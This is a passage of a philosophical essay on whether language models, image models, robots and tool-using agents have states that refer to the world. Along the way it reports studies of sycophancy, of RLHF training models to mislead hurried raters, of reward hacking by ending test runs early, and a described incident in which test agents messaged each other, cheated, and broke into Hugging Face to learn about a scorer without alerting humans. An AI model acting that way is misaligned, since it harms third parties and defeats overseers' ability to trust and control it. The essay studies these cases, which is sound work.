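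In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues built models somewhat like the one with two parts. They fine-tuned them to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. When a model gave Bob's wrong answer, probes on its middle layers could usually still recover the right one. This shows that a model can retain information about the right answer while training rewards it for giving a different one. The parallel to human ratings is only partial, because these models needed the right answers for all the prompts without Bob, and human ratings carry no marker like Bob's name to show which ones are wrong.

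Arai and Tsugawa suggest another solution, a consensus theory of truth for language models, which they base partly on training with human ratings. If truth for a chatbot is what people agree on, there is no gap between tracking truth and tracking opinion. But a simple version of this theory gives up too much to close the gap. "Warsaw" would remain a true answer until the raters heard the news about Kraków, and a chatbot could never share a mistake with all its raters.

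### Flattery and persuasion

Several studies have examined how far real training rewards something other than the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In one test, they asked a factual question, then told the chatbot they didn't think its answer was right and asked if it was sure. The chatbots often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions.

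The researchers then looked at thousands of pairs of answers that people had compared. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The researchers also had a reward model score a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception and a brief one that corrected it. The false answer scored higher 95 per cent of the time. When the true answer also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the false one.

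This is strong evidence that training partly rewarded agreement, but much weaker evidence that nothing in the chatbots tracked the truth. A chatbot that abandons a correct answer had that answer to begin with, so some of the failure must lie in how it used the information.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. They trained the models in the usual way, without encouraging them to mislead anyone. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known solutions. After the training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and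 18 for the programs.

The models had learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried but failed on other inputs, as the first row of the table would lead us to expect. For these tasks, training seems to have selected more for what would convince a hurried reader than for what is true. With unlimited time, the raters would presumably have caught more mistakes, and training would have favoured the truth more.

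Later models have had the same problem to different degrees. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On prompts designed to invite flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent.

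So developers can reduce flattery by measuring and penalising it, but people still like it. In another 2025 study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering replies as better.

Automatic checkers have a similar problem. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, while being trained to write code, learned to make programs stop before all the tests had run, in a way that counted as a success. It did this in many tasks until the developers fixed the fault.

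It is hard to say what a state that guided this behaviour would be about, because correct programs and early exits have nothing in common except that both produced a passing result. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have content that is partly or entirely alien, because training can select for features that affect the reward but don't match any human concept. A state that guided this behaviour may have content of this kind.

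### Beyond mathematics and code

Training with a proof checker doesn't reward flattery, as training on human ratings can. But the checker tests whether each line follows from earlier lines according to fixed rules, which is a fact about strings of symbols. A sceptic who thinks a language model's states are only about text could say this is still true of a model trained with a proof checker.

Rewards for working code are harder to dismiss in this way. When developers run a model's programs and reward the model for correct outputs, the reward depends on what a computer does with the code. Bender and Koller's imagined Java learner had no data about what a computer does with code. By their definition of a program's meaning, the rewarded model no longer learns from form alone.

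But none of this would give any of the chatbot's internal states the function of tracking coconuts. Suppose the chatbot learns to write stock-keeping software for a coconut shop. The tests check that selling 5 out of 12 leaves 7, and they would give the same results if the shop sold bricks. Selection gives a particular state the function of tracking a particular thing, so success with code doesn't ground the rest of a model's vocabulary.

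In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) expects the practical benefits of different kinds of feedback to be just as selective, with each kind helping mainly with tasks that need it. People's ratings should make answers fit the conversation better before making them more sensitive to the facts. Reynolds says it would count against the theory if each kind of feedback improved everything equally.

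Automatic checks can also work outside mathematics and code, because some answers can be tested against events. Someone could describe 100 coconuts to the chatbot, ask it which ones are dry, crack them all open, and reward the correct predictions. Forecasts of next week's weather could be checked in the same way. A person might still record the results, but her opinion wouldn't decide whether a coconut was dry, and the result could surprise her. Training like this would select for states that track the condition of coconuts, and Tom would have trouble explaining why that was the wrong kind of history.

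Many automatic checks of factual answers are less independent than this. A program can mark the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" by looking it up in a list, but a person wrote the list. If she wrote "Sydney", the program would reward that wrong answer, just as she would have. Tests for code can have the same problem if the programmer who wrote them was wrong about what the code should do.

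### Borrowed connections and a child taught by approval

A more radical objection would apply even if the raters never made mistakes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is a form of selection but thinks it selects for the wrong thing. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, and a child who gets "hot" wrong may be burned. When a chatbot gets something wrong, a rater compares its text with her own beliefs, and her judgment contributes to a number used to adjust the weights. Training selects the chatbot only for satisfying raters, and Cojocariu concludes that it borrows its connection to the world from them and has none of its own.

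Cojocariu points out that the frog both represents flies and needs to eat them. Sheepdogs don't depend on sheep in this way. Shepherds have bred them for centuries by choosing the dogs whose work they approved of, and a dog goes hungry over a lost sheep only if the shepherd decides that it should. Yet nobody concludes that the dog's states are about the shepherd's opinion of sheep rather than the sheep themselves.

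Cojocariu could reply that a sheepdog sees and smells the sheep, so it had its own connection to them before anyone approved of what it did. This is an important difference from a chatbot. But the objection then depends on the chatbot's lack of perception, not on someone else awarding the rewards. That makes it a grounding criterion, which has to account for people who learn about things they have never perceived.

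Children learn many such things from approval. Suppose a teacher praises five-year-old Mara for correct answers about animals, but the teacher thinks that bats are birds. Mara learns to say that bats are birds. If praise caused her state to be about the teacher's opinion, it would be correct, since the teacher does believe that bats are birds. But Mara is wrong about bats. So a state trained by approval is not always about the beliefs of whoever approves.

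Defenders of the human-beliefs objection can say that Mara already had thoughts about animals, and that the praise only taught her which of them to put together. She had seen birds, and perhaps bats, and she knew that her teacher was talking about them and not about the teacher's own beliefs. That seems right, and it distinguishes her from a chatbot in a principled way. But it also means that approval doesn't prevent a state from being about the world if it already was. Whether a chatbot's states were about anything before the raters got involved depends on pretraining, so looking at fine-tuning alone can't settle the human-beliefs objection.

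Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that any reference a language model has must derive from what people have said and done, but that it can still be a form of reference. We have no access to any private link in other people's heads, so we judge whether they are referring to Paris by whether they can distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and carry on a conversation about it. Rhee doesn't think that models refer as people do. But people also borrow reference, as Lucy did with "Peano", so showing that a model's connection to the world is borrowed doesn't show that it has none.

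Cojocariu's best example is about what happens when the world changes. Settlers on Mars bring a language model trained on Earth. For the settlers, "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. A current chatbot would probably avoid this if told it was on Mars, so suppose nobody tells it. Cojocariu says the model is then like a map of Earth, "connected to nothing underfoot".

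But the recommendation is dangerous because it is wrong about what is outside. A settler who slept through the journey and thought she was still on Earth could make the same mistake, and we wouldn't say her thoughts had no content. She could discover her mistake by looking through a window, whereas the model has no way of finding out, and its weights will stay the same until someone retrains it.

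According to Reynolds, a system can have states with content and still lack "corrective control", which requires a working way to notice and repair new mistakes. Past ratings can leave their effects in a chatbot's weights, but they can't provide information about anything that changed afterwards. For example, a laboratory instrument and a chatbot might both report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, the chatbot because that is the sort of number found in such reports. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the instrument would have given a different number if the sample had contained more lead.

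## Models with images, robot bodies and tools

If someone connected the chatbot to the laboratory instrument, the chatbot's report about the lead would also depend on how much lead was in the sample. Developers now connect language models to cameras, robot arms, search engines and sensors, but some of these connections may not answer Tom's complaint. Such a connection can give the model a new channel, so that what reaches it depends on the world in a new way. The model gains a new history only if further training keeps some internal states because they track what comes through the channel, so attaching a camera to a finished model adds a channel but no new history.

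### Matching pictures with words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image's vector becomes more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to the others. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, the penalty for image i is

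−ln( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

where τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Each caption has a penalty of the same form.

Suppose the batch has captions for a coconut, a mango and a telegraph, and their s/τ values for a photograph of the coconut are 3, 1 and 0. The right caption then has a probability of 0.84, and the penalty is 0.17. If the coconut and mango values were swapped, the right caption's probability would be 0.11 and the penalty 2.17.

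Captioned photographs would solve the octopus's problem with the gulls. If captions that mention "Pip" always appear with pictures of a black beak, he can no longer swap the two names without mismatching captions and pictures.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer to anything. They accept that CLIP is causally connected to the world, because people took the photographs and described what was in them. But CLIP is trained only to match images with descriptions, and they see nothing in that training that would make it track anything beyond what matching requires.

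Matching pictures with captions may, however, require a network to track what was in front of the camera. A coconut can be green or hairy, whole or halved, or partly hidden behind a bottle, and people can describe it in many ways. In every case, there was a coconut in front of the camera. A network that tracks this can match new pictures, much as a text predictor that tracks whether a coconut is fresh can predict new kitchen diaries. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar argument about text in some limited domains, so it is odd that they are more doubtful about CLIP.

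Their doubt is more convincing about relations between things. If only one caption in the batch mentions a gull and a crab, CLIP can match it to its image without identifying which animal is chasing the other. They cite evidence that training on matching captions to images teaches a model much less about sentence structure than training on text does.

Other systems attach an image network to an existing language model. In building Flamingo, a 2022 system, DeepMind froze the language model's weights and trained only the parts that feed it information from images. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model in such a system keeps whatever reference it already had and gains none. But if Mara sends a photograph of a crack in her coconut, the crack can change the system's answer. The frozen model has gained a channel to her coconut, although it has to use states it acquired from text. Google's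 Gemini learned from text and images together, so its training could also have selected new states.

### How models and people rate words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Six of the 18 scales asked how much people experience something through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five asked how much they experience it by moving various parts of the body. The other seven asked about qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy its meaning is to imagine.

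The researchers gave similar instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| Scales | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 28 | 16 |
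| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the good results on the sensory and motor scales.

Xu and colleagues also compared whole patterns of ratings. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles when the other senses are counted too. They calculated how far apart each pair of words was in a person's ratings and in a model's, then correlated the two sets of distances. For OpenAI's models, the correlation was about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, and about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. So models don't always do worse on movement than on the senses. Where they do, Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, or that knowledge of it may depend more on having a body.

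To estimate the effect of images, the researchers measured how closely people's ratings on each scale correlated with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and about zero for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on scales more closely related to sight. This relationship explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement for the GPT models and 26 per cent for PaLM and Gemini.

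This is some evidence that images helped, but the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to isolate the effect of images. Their results for taste suggest that something else helped too. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below, even though a photograph of a coconut doesn't show what it tastes like. Gemini had also learned from images, but its gap on taste was 5.03, hardly better than PaLM's 5.46.

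It is also unclear how the ratings bear on meaning. One scale was for how exciting "human beings think each word is", which is a question about people. A model could have very little information about how people use their torsos and still have states about coconuts. Blind and sighted people also disagree about the colours of animals, yet both groups mean something by the animals' names.

A model might learn to give humanlike ratings without any senses. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings made a model much better at estimating the age at which people learn words. The paper suggests fine-tuning as an alternative to training on several kinds of input. If fine-tuning also worked for taste ratings, we couldn't tell from a good score whether the model had any connection to flavours other than through people's reports.

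### Plugging the sensorigraph into a robot

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and does. They expect a network trained on its recordings to talk better than a language model, because the recordings contain more information about what happens when people act on things. But they see this as a difference of degree, on a scale that runs from text models through image models to the sensorigraph network. Since even this network receives only recordings, they conclude that images and bodies aren't sufficient for reference. They argue that images and bodies aren't necessary either, because a model can meet both of their conditions without them.

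Harnad thinks something like a body is necessary. In *Vector Grounding?*, he asks for "a direct analog connection" between the words in a speaker's head and the things they refer to, which he explains as the capacity to recognise and handle those things.

Suppose engineers connect the trained sensorigraph network to a camera and two robot arms without changing its weights, and it takes the coconut out of a bowl of fruit. On Harnad's view, the network now has an important part of what it lacked, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's view implies that the connection hasn't changed what its states are about.

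The second view seems better here. The woman who lost her sight, touch and movement at sixty still meant apples by "apple", so losing the connection doesn't remove the meaning. It would be strange if just connecting a model to a camera or robot body could supply it.

But this assumes that the network's states were already about coconuts, which the thought experiment was meant to make us doubt. In some of the recordings, someone shakes a coconut and then hears either a slosh or nothing. A network that tracks whether the coconut has water in it will predict the next sound better. Training on such recordings could select states for tracking water in coconuts, by Coelho Mollo and Millière's own argument about text prediction. The sensorigraph may well show that sensory connections aren't what gives a state its reference, but it isn't a convincing example of a system that has those connections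 and no reference.

The claim that understanding doesn't require images or a body depends on whether training on text can select states for tracking the world. Even if text training can do this, a camera gives a model access to many facts that nobody has written down, such as the crack in Mara's coconut.

### Robots that learn from what they do

SayCan, which Google researchers described in 2022, attached a language model to a robot that already had a set of skills. Given an instruction, such as a request for something to open a coconut with, the language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step. A separate network used the camera to estimate how likely each skill was to work. The robot then chose the skill for which the product of the two estimates was highest.

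| Skill | Useful | Likely to work | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the knife | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Pick up the hammer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The knife is out of reach, so the robot fetches the hammer. The language model receives nothing from the camera, and its weights stay the same if the robot drops the hammer. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot body adds nothing to what the language model's states are about. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to the separate network, which learned from attempts that had succeeded or failed.

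A vision-language-action model handles language, vision and movement in one network. Google's RT-2 started as a model trained on images and text. Its developers then trained it on recordings of robots at work, with the movements written as tokens, so that it could produce a movement as the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such training plausibly gives a model's states new functions, because tracking where things are helps the robot move them.

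Current models learn from a wider mixture of data. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the training data for Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series combine images, language, the state of the robot's own body, recorded movements and descriptions of tasks. A robot that learns from such data to recognise cups and pick them up has roughly what Harnad asks for, but only for the word "cup".

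Learning from recorded movements isn't quite the same as learning from results. Suppose a person steers a robot's hand towards a coconut, and training rewards the model for predicting her movements, including any misses. A sceptic could therefore say that the model's states are about what demonstrators do, just as a chatbot's might be about what raters believe. But she usually steers the hand to where the coconut is, so the model has to track the coconut to predict her movements well.

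Reinforcement learning can reward the result directly. For its π*0.6 model, released in November 2025, Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations and human corrections with the robot's own attempts at tasks such as making espresso. Training favoured actions that made success more likely. If the gripper misses the cup, the attempt fails, regardless of where the demonstrator thought the cup was.

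People may still have to judge whether an attempt succeeded, and a robot can learn to mislead them. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand, trained on people's ratings, that learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This would have been harder if a sensor in the gripper had measured success instead.

The new functions would also be limited to what matters for the task. Training a robot to pick up coconuts would select states for tracking their position, shape and weight, but not for tracking whether they had gone bad. The robot would have to answer Mara's question using what it had learned from text.

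### A thermometer in the fridge

A model can also get information about the world through software, without a robot body. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model and a harness, ordinary code that writes prompts for the model, runs tools for it and keeps track of the task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków after the model's training ended and Mara asked for the capital, the harness could search the web and paste the results into the model's input. The model could then answer "Kraków". This information is newer than the training data, but it usually still comes from text that somebody wrote.

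A language model connected to a thermometer gets information that nobody wrote down. Suppose Mara puts pieces of fresh coconut in the fridge and asks a chatbot whether the fridge is cold enough. The model writes a request for the temperature, the software around it reads a sensor in the fridge, and "9.4 °C" appears in the model's input. The chatbot replies that the fridge is too warm.

The model has a causal link to the temperature. If the fridge had been at 3.1 degrees, the model would have received a different number and probably given a different answer.

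The thermometer reading doesn't give the model a sensorimotor link in Harnad's sense, because the model can tell cold things from warm ones only by reading a number. People also use instruments to detect things they can't sense, such as radioactivity, but Harnad could say that they understand the readings through other words that they have grounded directly. A thermometer and a robot's digital camera both produce numbers, so he has to base the distinction on what the system can do with them, such as recognising a coconut it has never seen before and picking it up.

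It is harder to say whether anything in the model has the function of tracking the temperature of Mara's fridge. The sensor has that function because engineers made it to measure temperature. The model was never trained on this fridge, but one of its states could still have the function, much as the new colour of Millikan's chameleon has the function of matching the branch. If training selected a mechanism for using whatever facts appear in the input, that mechanism could give a new state the function of matching this fridge's temperature. A sceptic could reply that the state's function is only to match the text "9.4 °C".

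Further training could make the temperature itself matter. Suppose developers train the model with reinforcement learning on 100 fridges, half of them too warm. The sensor is stuck at 4 degrees in 10 of the fridges, 5 of which are too warm. The model can rely on the reading, or it can check whether the sensor is stuck and, if so, use another one.

| What earns a point | Believes the reading | Checks the sensor |
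|---|---|---|
| The program returns a number | 100 | 100 |
| The model is right about the fridge | 95 | 100 |

Developers could count a use of the tool as successful when the program returns a number, or when the model is right about the fridge's temperature. Rewarding the first selects only for writing requests that work. Rewarding the second favours states that follow the temperature even when the reading is wrong, but developers would need an independent thermometer to score the model's answers, because otherwise a stuck sensor would also corrupt the reward.

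The remaining criterion is intention. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that models have the intentions that meaning requires, partly because training on text alone gives them no information about the things that words refer to. This argument is much weaker for a model that has received a reading from the fridge. A sceptic could still say that the model's request for the reading was only more text, and that the model doesn't intend anything by its answer.

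Interpretationism is more favourable to the model, because it attributes beliefs and desires to a system if they explain its behaviour well. Suppose the first request fails, the model tries a second sensor, and when that fails too, it asks Mara to look at the display on the door. We could predict this behaviour by supposing that the model wants to find out the temperature.

Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's essay, asks how a trained model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that could run the fridge itself. Such a controller sets the cooling power to

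u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

where e is how far the temperature is above the target. The second term depends on how warm the fridge has been over time, and the third on how fast its temperature is changing. Engineers adjust the three constants until the fridge stays at the right temperature. The controller's states carry information about the fridge, and the engineers kept the settings because they used this information well. So the controller seems to meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for reference.

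They could accept this, since they don't claim that reference requires understanding or even a mind. It is less absurd than saying that a thermostat has beliefs. But if a fridge controller can meet their conditions for reference, Tom has little reason to be impressed when a chatbot does too.

### Which part has the content

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the base model, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool calls over time. They suggest that different parts may get content from different histories.

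One way to find out is to ask which part would be at fault if Mara got the wrong answer. If the sensor reads 9.4 when the fridge is at 4 degrees, the sensor is wrong, and the model has done its job by reporting that the fridge is too warm, as in Papineau's example of a heart that pumps normally while the lungs fail. If the sensor is right and the model outputs that 9.4 degrees is cold enough, the model is at fault. If the harness inserts the oven's temperature instead, the sensor and the model may both be working properly, but the assembly as a whole misrepresents the fridge.

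The base model's weights can't represent the fridge's present temperature, because they were the same yesterday, when the temperature was different. The activity in the network can represent it, but that activity ends when the model finishes its answer. If the harness saves "fridge, 9.4 °C, 10:15" in a file, the information stays available while the model isn't running.

Mara turns down the thermostat, and the harness checks the fridge every half hour. The readings are 9.4, 7.1, 5.0 and 4.2 degrees. One of the model's states can represent that the fridge is cooling if the model receives all four readings, but not if it receives only the latest one, with no record of the others. The harness could still compare each reading with the one before and stop checking once the temperature is steady, in which case the loop tracks the cooling although the model doesn't.

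A model and its harness can also have a history as a combined system. Developers often leave the model's weights unchanged, try several harnesses and keep the one that makes the whole system work best. This selection may give the system functions that the base model lacks. Similarly, even if SayCan's language model gained no new reference from its robot body, the robot as a whole may have had states about the hammer.

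The claim that the chatbot, the harness and the sensor together represent the temperature of the fridge resembles the reply to Searle that the whole room understands Chinese. The claim about the fridge is weaker, because the three could represent its temperature without understanding anything.

### Systems and criteria

In the table, a system has a sensorimotor link if it can recognise and handle some of the things it has words for. A causal link can be direct or go through people's writing. A system has a selected function if training kept one of its states because that state tracked something in the world beyond text or pictures. This assumes that training counts as selection. The last column covers whether the system intends to say something about the world.

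| System | Sensorimotor link | Causal link | Selected function | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained text model | Not met: it receives only text | Met: people wrote the text about real things | Disputed: tracking the world can help prediction, but the target is text | Disputed: it will continue a text in anyone's voice |
| Text-only chatbot trained on ratings | Not met: it receives only text | Met: through writers and raters | Disputed: ratings may reward truth or agreement with raters | Disputed: beliefs and desires may explain its answers, but it chooses words partly at random |
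| CLIP | Not met: it can recognise things in pictures but can't handle them | Met: through photographs and captions | Disputed: matching may require tracking what was photographed | Not met: it only scores matches |
| SayCan's language model | Not met: other parts control the camera and arm | Met: through its training text | Disputed: the robot's results never changed its weights | Disputed: it ranks steps towards a goal that someone else set |
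| Robot model trained on demonstrations | Met: for things it can recognise and handle | Met: through cameras and sensors in its body | Disputed: the target is a person's movement, which depends on where things are | Disputed: its movements seem purposeful but imitate a person's |
| Robot model trained on results | Met: for things it can recognise and handle | Met: through cameras and sensors in its body | Met: for whatever affects success at its tasks | Disputed: a goal explains how it moves, but perhaps not what it means by words |
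| Chatbot that only reads the thermometer | Not met: it can't tell cold from warm without the number | Met: the reading depends on the fridge | Disputed: an old mechanism may give a new state this function | Disputed: trying another sensor suggests a goal, but the request is also just text |
| Chatbot rewarded for being right about fridges | Not met: it can't tell cold from warm without the number | Met: the readings depend on the fridge | Met: for temperature, if an independent thermometer decides the reward | Disputed: checking for faults suggests a goal, but training rewarded it |

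## An agent that does harm: does it matter whether it understood?

A chatbot that only reads a thermometer can't do much harm, but developers also build agents that run programs and connect to other computers. In July 2026, many of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and the agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages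 and files within a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face and obtained some private data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks were ones that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents soon found a way to get the answers by cheating. But some had read a paper about the test, and they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out more about this scorer. In fact OpenAI's scorer made no such check,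 so the agents could have just submitted the answers they had.

METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

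On this account, the agents expected a check and wanted to find out about the scorer. If Tom is right that nothing in a language model is about anything, then strictly speaking this account is false. We would instead have to say that text about the scorer changed the agents' internal states, which caused them to send certain commands. But Hugging Face would have lost the same data, and OpenAI would have had the same reasons to improve its isolation, monitoring and training. The new account would also be less useful. If we suppose that the agents expected a check, we can predict that they would keep working after they had the answers, which is hard to predict from the commands they had sent so far.

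### Searle on malevolent machines

Some people think that machines are less of a threat if they have no mind. Searle argued this in his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In a passage that Hibbard (2014) quotes in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Searle wrote that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that the prospect of them killing us all on their own was therefore "not a real danger". He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill people, but he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires.

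He seems to argue that a machine would turn on us by itself only if it had a malicious motivation, and that only something conscious can have one. Computers aren't conscious, in his view, so they won't turn on us.

Even if Searle is right about consciousness, he still needs to assume that only malice could make a machine attack people without being told to. The Hugging Face incident is a good counterexample. None of the motives in METR's classification was a wish to hurt Hugging Face, and OpenAI says that no human directed the agents to do what they did. Searle could reply that people gave the agents their tasks, but nobody had asked for an attack on another company, and people worry about powerful machines doing this kind of thing unasked.

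The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in a reply to critics of Bostrom why a system can do harm without malice, and MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his argument. If a system is maximising something that depends on only k of the n variables it can affect, it will often push the other n − k variables to extreme values, and we may care about some of them.

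For example, suppose an agent's score is its chance of solving a task, and breaking into one more computer would raise that chance from 0.30 to 0.31. An agent that maximises its score will break in, however much this harms the computer's owner, because the owner's losses aren't part of the score. If the developers subtract 0.05 from the score for each break-in, breaking in would leave the agent with 0.26, so it will stay out. We can predict both choices without asking whether the agent wants to harm the owner.

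Searle accepted that a computer might in principle reproduce all of a person's outward behaviour. Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, uses this against him. Such a computer would need internal structures that played the role of the person's beliefs and desires. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, with "z" for "zombie". A chess program that learns by playing against itself might come to favour positions with both its rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to. Its opponent faces the same moves whether the program wants its rooks there or, as Searle could say, only z-wants them there. Likewise, a machine with a z-desire to get rid of us would be as dangerous as one with a real desire.

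Searle also wrote that if a machine's inner processes are wrong, its behaviour is irrelevant. Hibbard thinks this is backwards, because the danger of a machine lies in what it does, and Searle's remark is indeed a bad guide to whether a machine is safe. But Searle was writing about attempts to build an artificial brain that does what real brains do. His remark is more reasonable there, since a machine could behave like a person without showing us how a brain produces consciousness.

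### The same state and the same input

Häggström's argument is about consciousness and desires, but a similar one applies to the history requirement. Two systems in the same physical state that receive the same input will behave alike, whatever happened to them before. If some chance is involved, they will have the same probability of doing each thing:

P(action | state, input, history) = P(action | state, input)

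So once we know a system's current state and input, knowing its history doesn't improve our predictions of what it will do. The past can affect what the system does only through the traces it left in the system or through the current input. A chatbot can use what Mara said five minutes ago because her words are still in its input.

Suppose the computer whose memory filled with random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights had taken the place of one of OpenAI's agents in July. With the same software, the same messages from other agents, and the same random choices between tokens, it would have sent exactly the same commands. On Millikan's theory its states would have been about nothing, like Swampman's, but the commands would have done the same harm to Hugging Face.

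The incident also shows how much a model's actions can depend on its input when its weights and their history stay the same. Nearly all the activity came from one internal model, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 per cent. Yet some agents coordinated the work while others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of its public chatbot can make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

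Some kinds of grounding matter in a way that history doesn't, because they change the agent's input. An agent with a working camera or internet connection receives different information when the world is different, and may act differently as a result. The formula allows for this, and rules out only an effect of the connection on behaviour beyond the effects of the information it carries and the traces it has left in the system.

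A defender of the history requirement might object that the formula takes for granted what counts as the same action. A thief who copies private files is stealing, but the chance-made model may not be stealing when it sends the same commands, because stealing requires an intention and on some theories the model can't have one. This is a reasonable point about how to describe the action, and it may matter for blame, but the files are copied whether or not the action counts as stealing.

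### Fodor's solipsism and Dretske's answer

Fodor (1980) made a related argument about people in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*. He started from the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. A computation depends only on the formal properties of its symbols, roughly their shapes. Whether a symbol is true, or what it refers to, makes no difference to the computation unless it affects the symbol's form. So Fodor thought that psychologists should explain behaviour by how people represent the world to themselves, and leave out how those representations relate to the world.

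When Mara mistakes a brown wooden ball for a coconut, she reaches for it just as she would reach for a real one. We can explain this by how she represents the ball, without mentioning that she is wrong. We can explain the agents' search for information about the scorer in the same way. They represented the scorer as checking how they got their answers, and would have searched in the same way if this had been true.

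But whether behaviour succeeds depends on the world. Fodor's method can explain why the agents tried to get round a check, but not why this couldn't improve their scores. To explain that, we need to know that the check didn't exist. Someone assessing a risk usually needs both kinds of explanation, because an attack that would succeed is worse than one that wouldn't.

Dretske thought that history explains something about behaviour that the present state does not. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004), he distinguishes two kinds of cause. When you move a mouse and the cursor moves, the triggering cause is your moving the mouse. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they make moving the mouse have this effect and not another. Dretske argues that facts about what a state represents can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though events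 in the brain trigger it.

A message saying that a task is impossible might lead an agent to search for ways to cheat. To explain why, we would look at the agent's training. If training rewarded it for cheating on earlier tasks, we have an explanation that we couldn't get just by following the signals through the network.

This seems right and is compatible with the formula. Dretske asks why a state has the effects it has, while the formula is for predicting those effects when we already know the state. The chance-made model's states have their effects only because its numbers happened to come out that way, but its behaviour would still be the same.

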